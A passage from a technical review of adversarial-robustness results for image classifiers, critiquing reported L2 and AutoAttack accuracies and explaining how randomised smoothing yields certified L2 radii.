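To find out why the L2 attack works poorly on the new network, Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. It was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, where the gradients pointed in similar directions, and about −0.2 on the new network, so successive steps partly cancelled out. They attribute this to the randomness in training. Steps that are too long for a curved loss surface could produce the same pattern, and the attack's step size of 0.3 is more than half of RobustBench's entire L2 bound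 for CIFAR-10. Repeating the attack with much shorter steps would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The L2 attack also works poorly on some ordinary networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 with no defence kept 67.6% accuracy at the bound of 7.0, which allows an average change of about 32 levels per pixel value. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn smoother representations. But images made on a related network lowered the accuracy to 58.0%, so the direct attack missed some adversarial examples.

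They acknowledge that the advantage largely disappears under AutoAttack, whose first component reduced accuracy to 16.7% for the new network and 15.4% for the ordinary one. They give the bound for this test as 7.0 without naming the norm, but the results are so close to those of sign-based PGD at 8/255 that it was probably 7/255 in the L-infinity norm. If so, the drop from 55.8% comes partly from the change of norm, not only from a stronger attack.

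A network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 32.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after all four components of AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training in the same study. However, the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the others for 100, so the extra exposure to adversarial examples may explain some of the gain. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-label version of ImageNet, the difference after all four components was about one percentage point. All these accuracies are far below the best on RobustBench.

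Zou and colleagues also found that the new network's wrong answers under attack had lower confidence scores. This may also be because the attack makes little progress, since wrong labels get extreme scores only when the attack keeps widening the logit gap.

### Certified bounds

A classifier that resists every attack in a test might still fail against a better one. A certified bound rules this out for a particular image with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label.

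Randomised smoothing provides such bounds for any classifier, however large. The program adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy image, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the underlying classifier gives label A to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the centre of the noise. For a given $p$, the classifier that suffers most from this shift has a flat border at right angles to $\delta$, and for that classifier the share of label A falls to

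$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Any other classifier loses no more than this. The share stays above one half, and A remains the answer, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and a $p$ of 99%, the certified radius $R$ is 1.16. The program can't compute $p$ exactly, so it uses a lower bound estimated from the sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of certainty, such as 99.9%. At 99.9%, even if all 100,000 noisy copies get label A, the bound is only about 99.993%, which limits the radius to 1.9.

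That is small compared with the perturbations I-FGSM makes to large photographs. Changing every value in a 299 by 299 pixel image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 8.1. Certifying a radius that large from 100,000 copies would require a $\sigma$ of at least 2.1, more than twice the pixel range, and noise that strong would hide the picture. The method is more useful against small L2 perturbations than against perturbations of the L-infinity sizes common in tests of I-FGSM.

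The guarantee covers every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. Masked gradients can't inflate it because the proof doesn't use gradients. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many passes for each image. It also ensures only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong.

The share of test images with a correct and certified label is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. The 62.12% on ImageNet is accuracy under attack, which is only an upper limit, so a better attack could still lower it.
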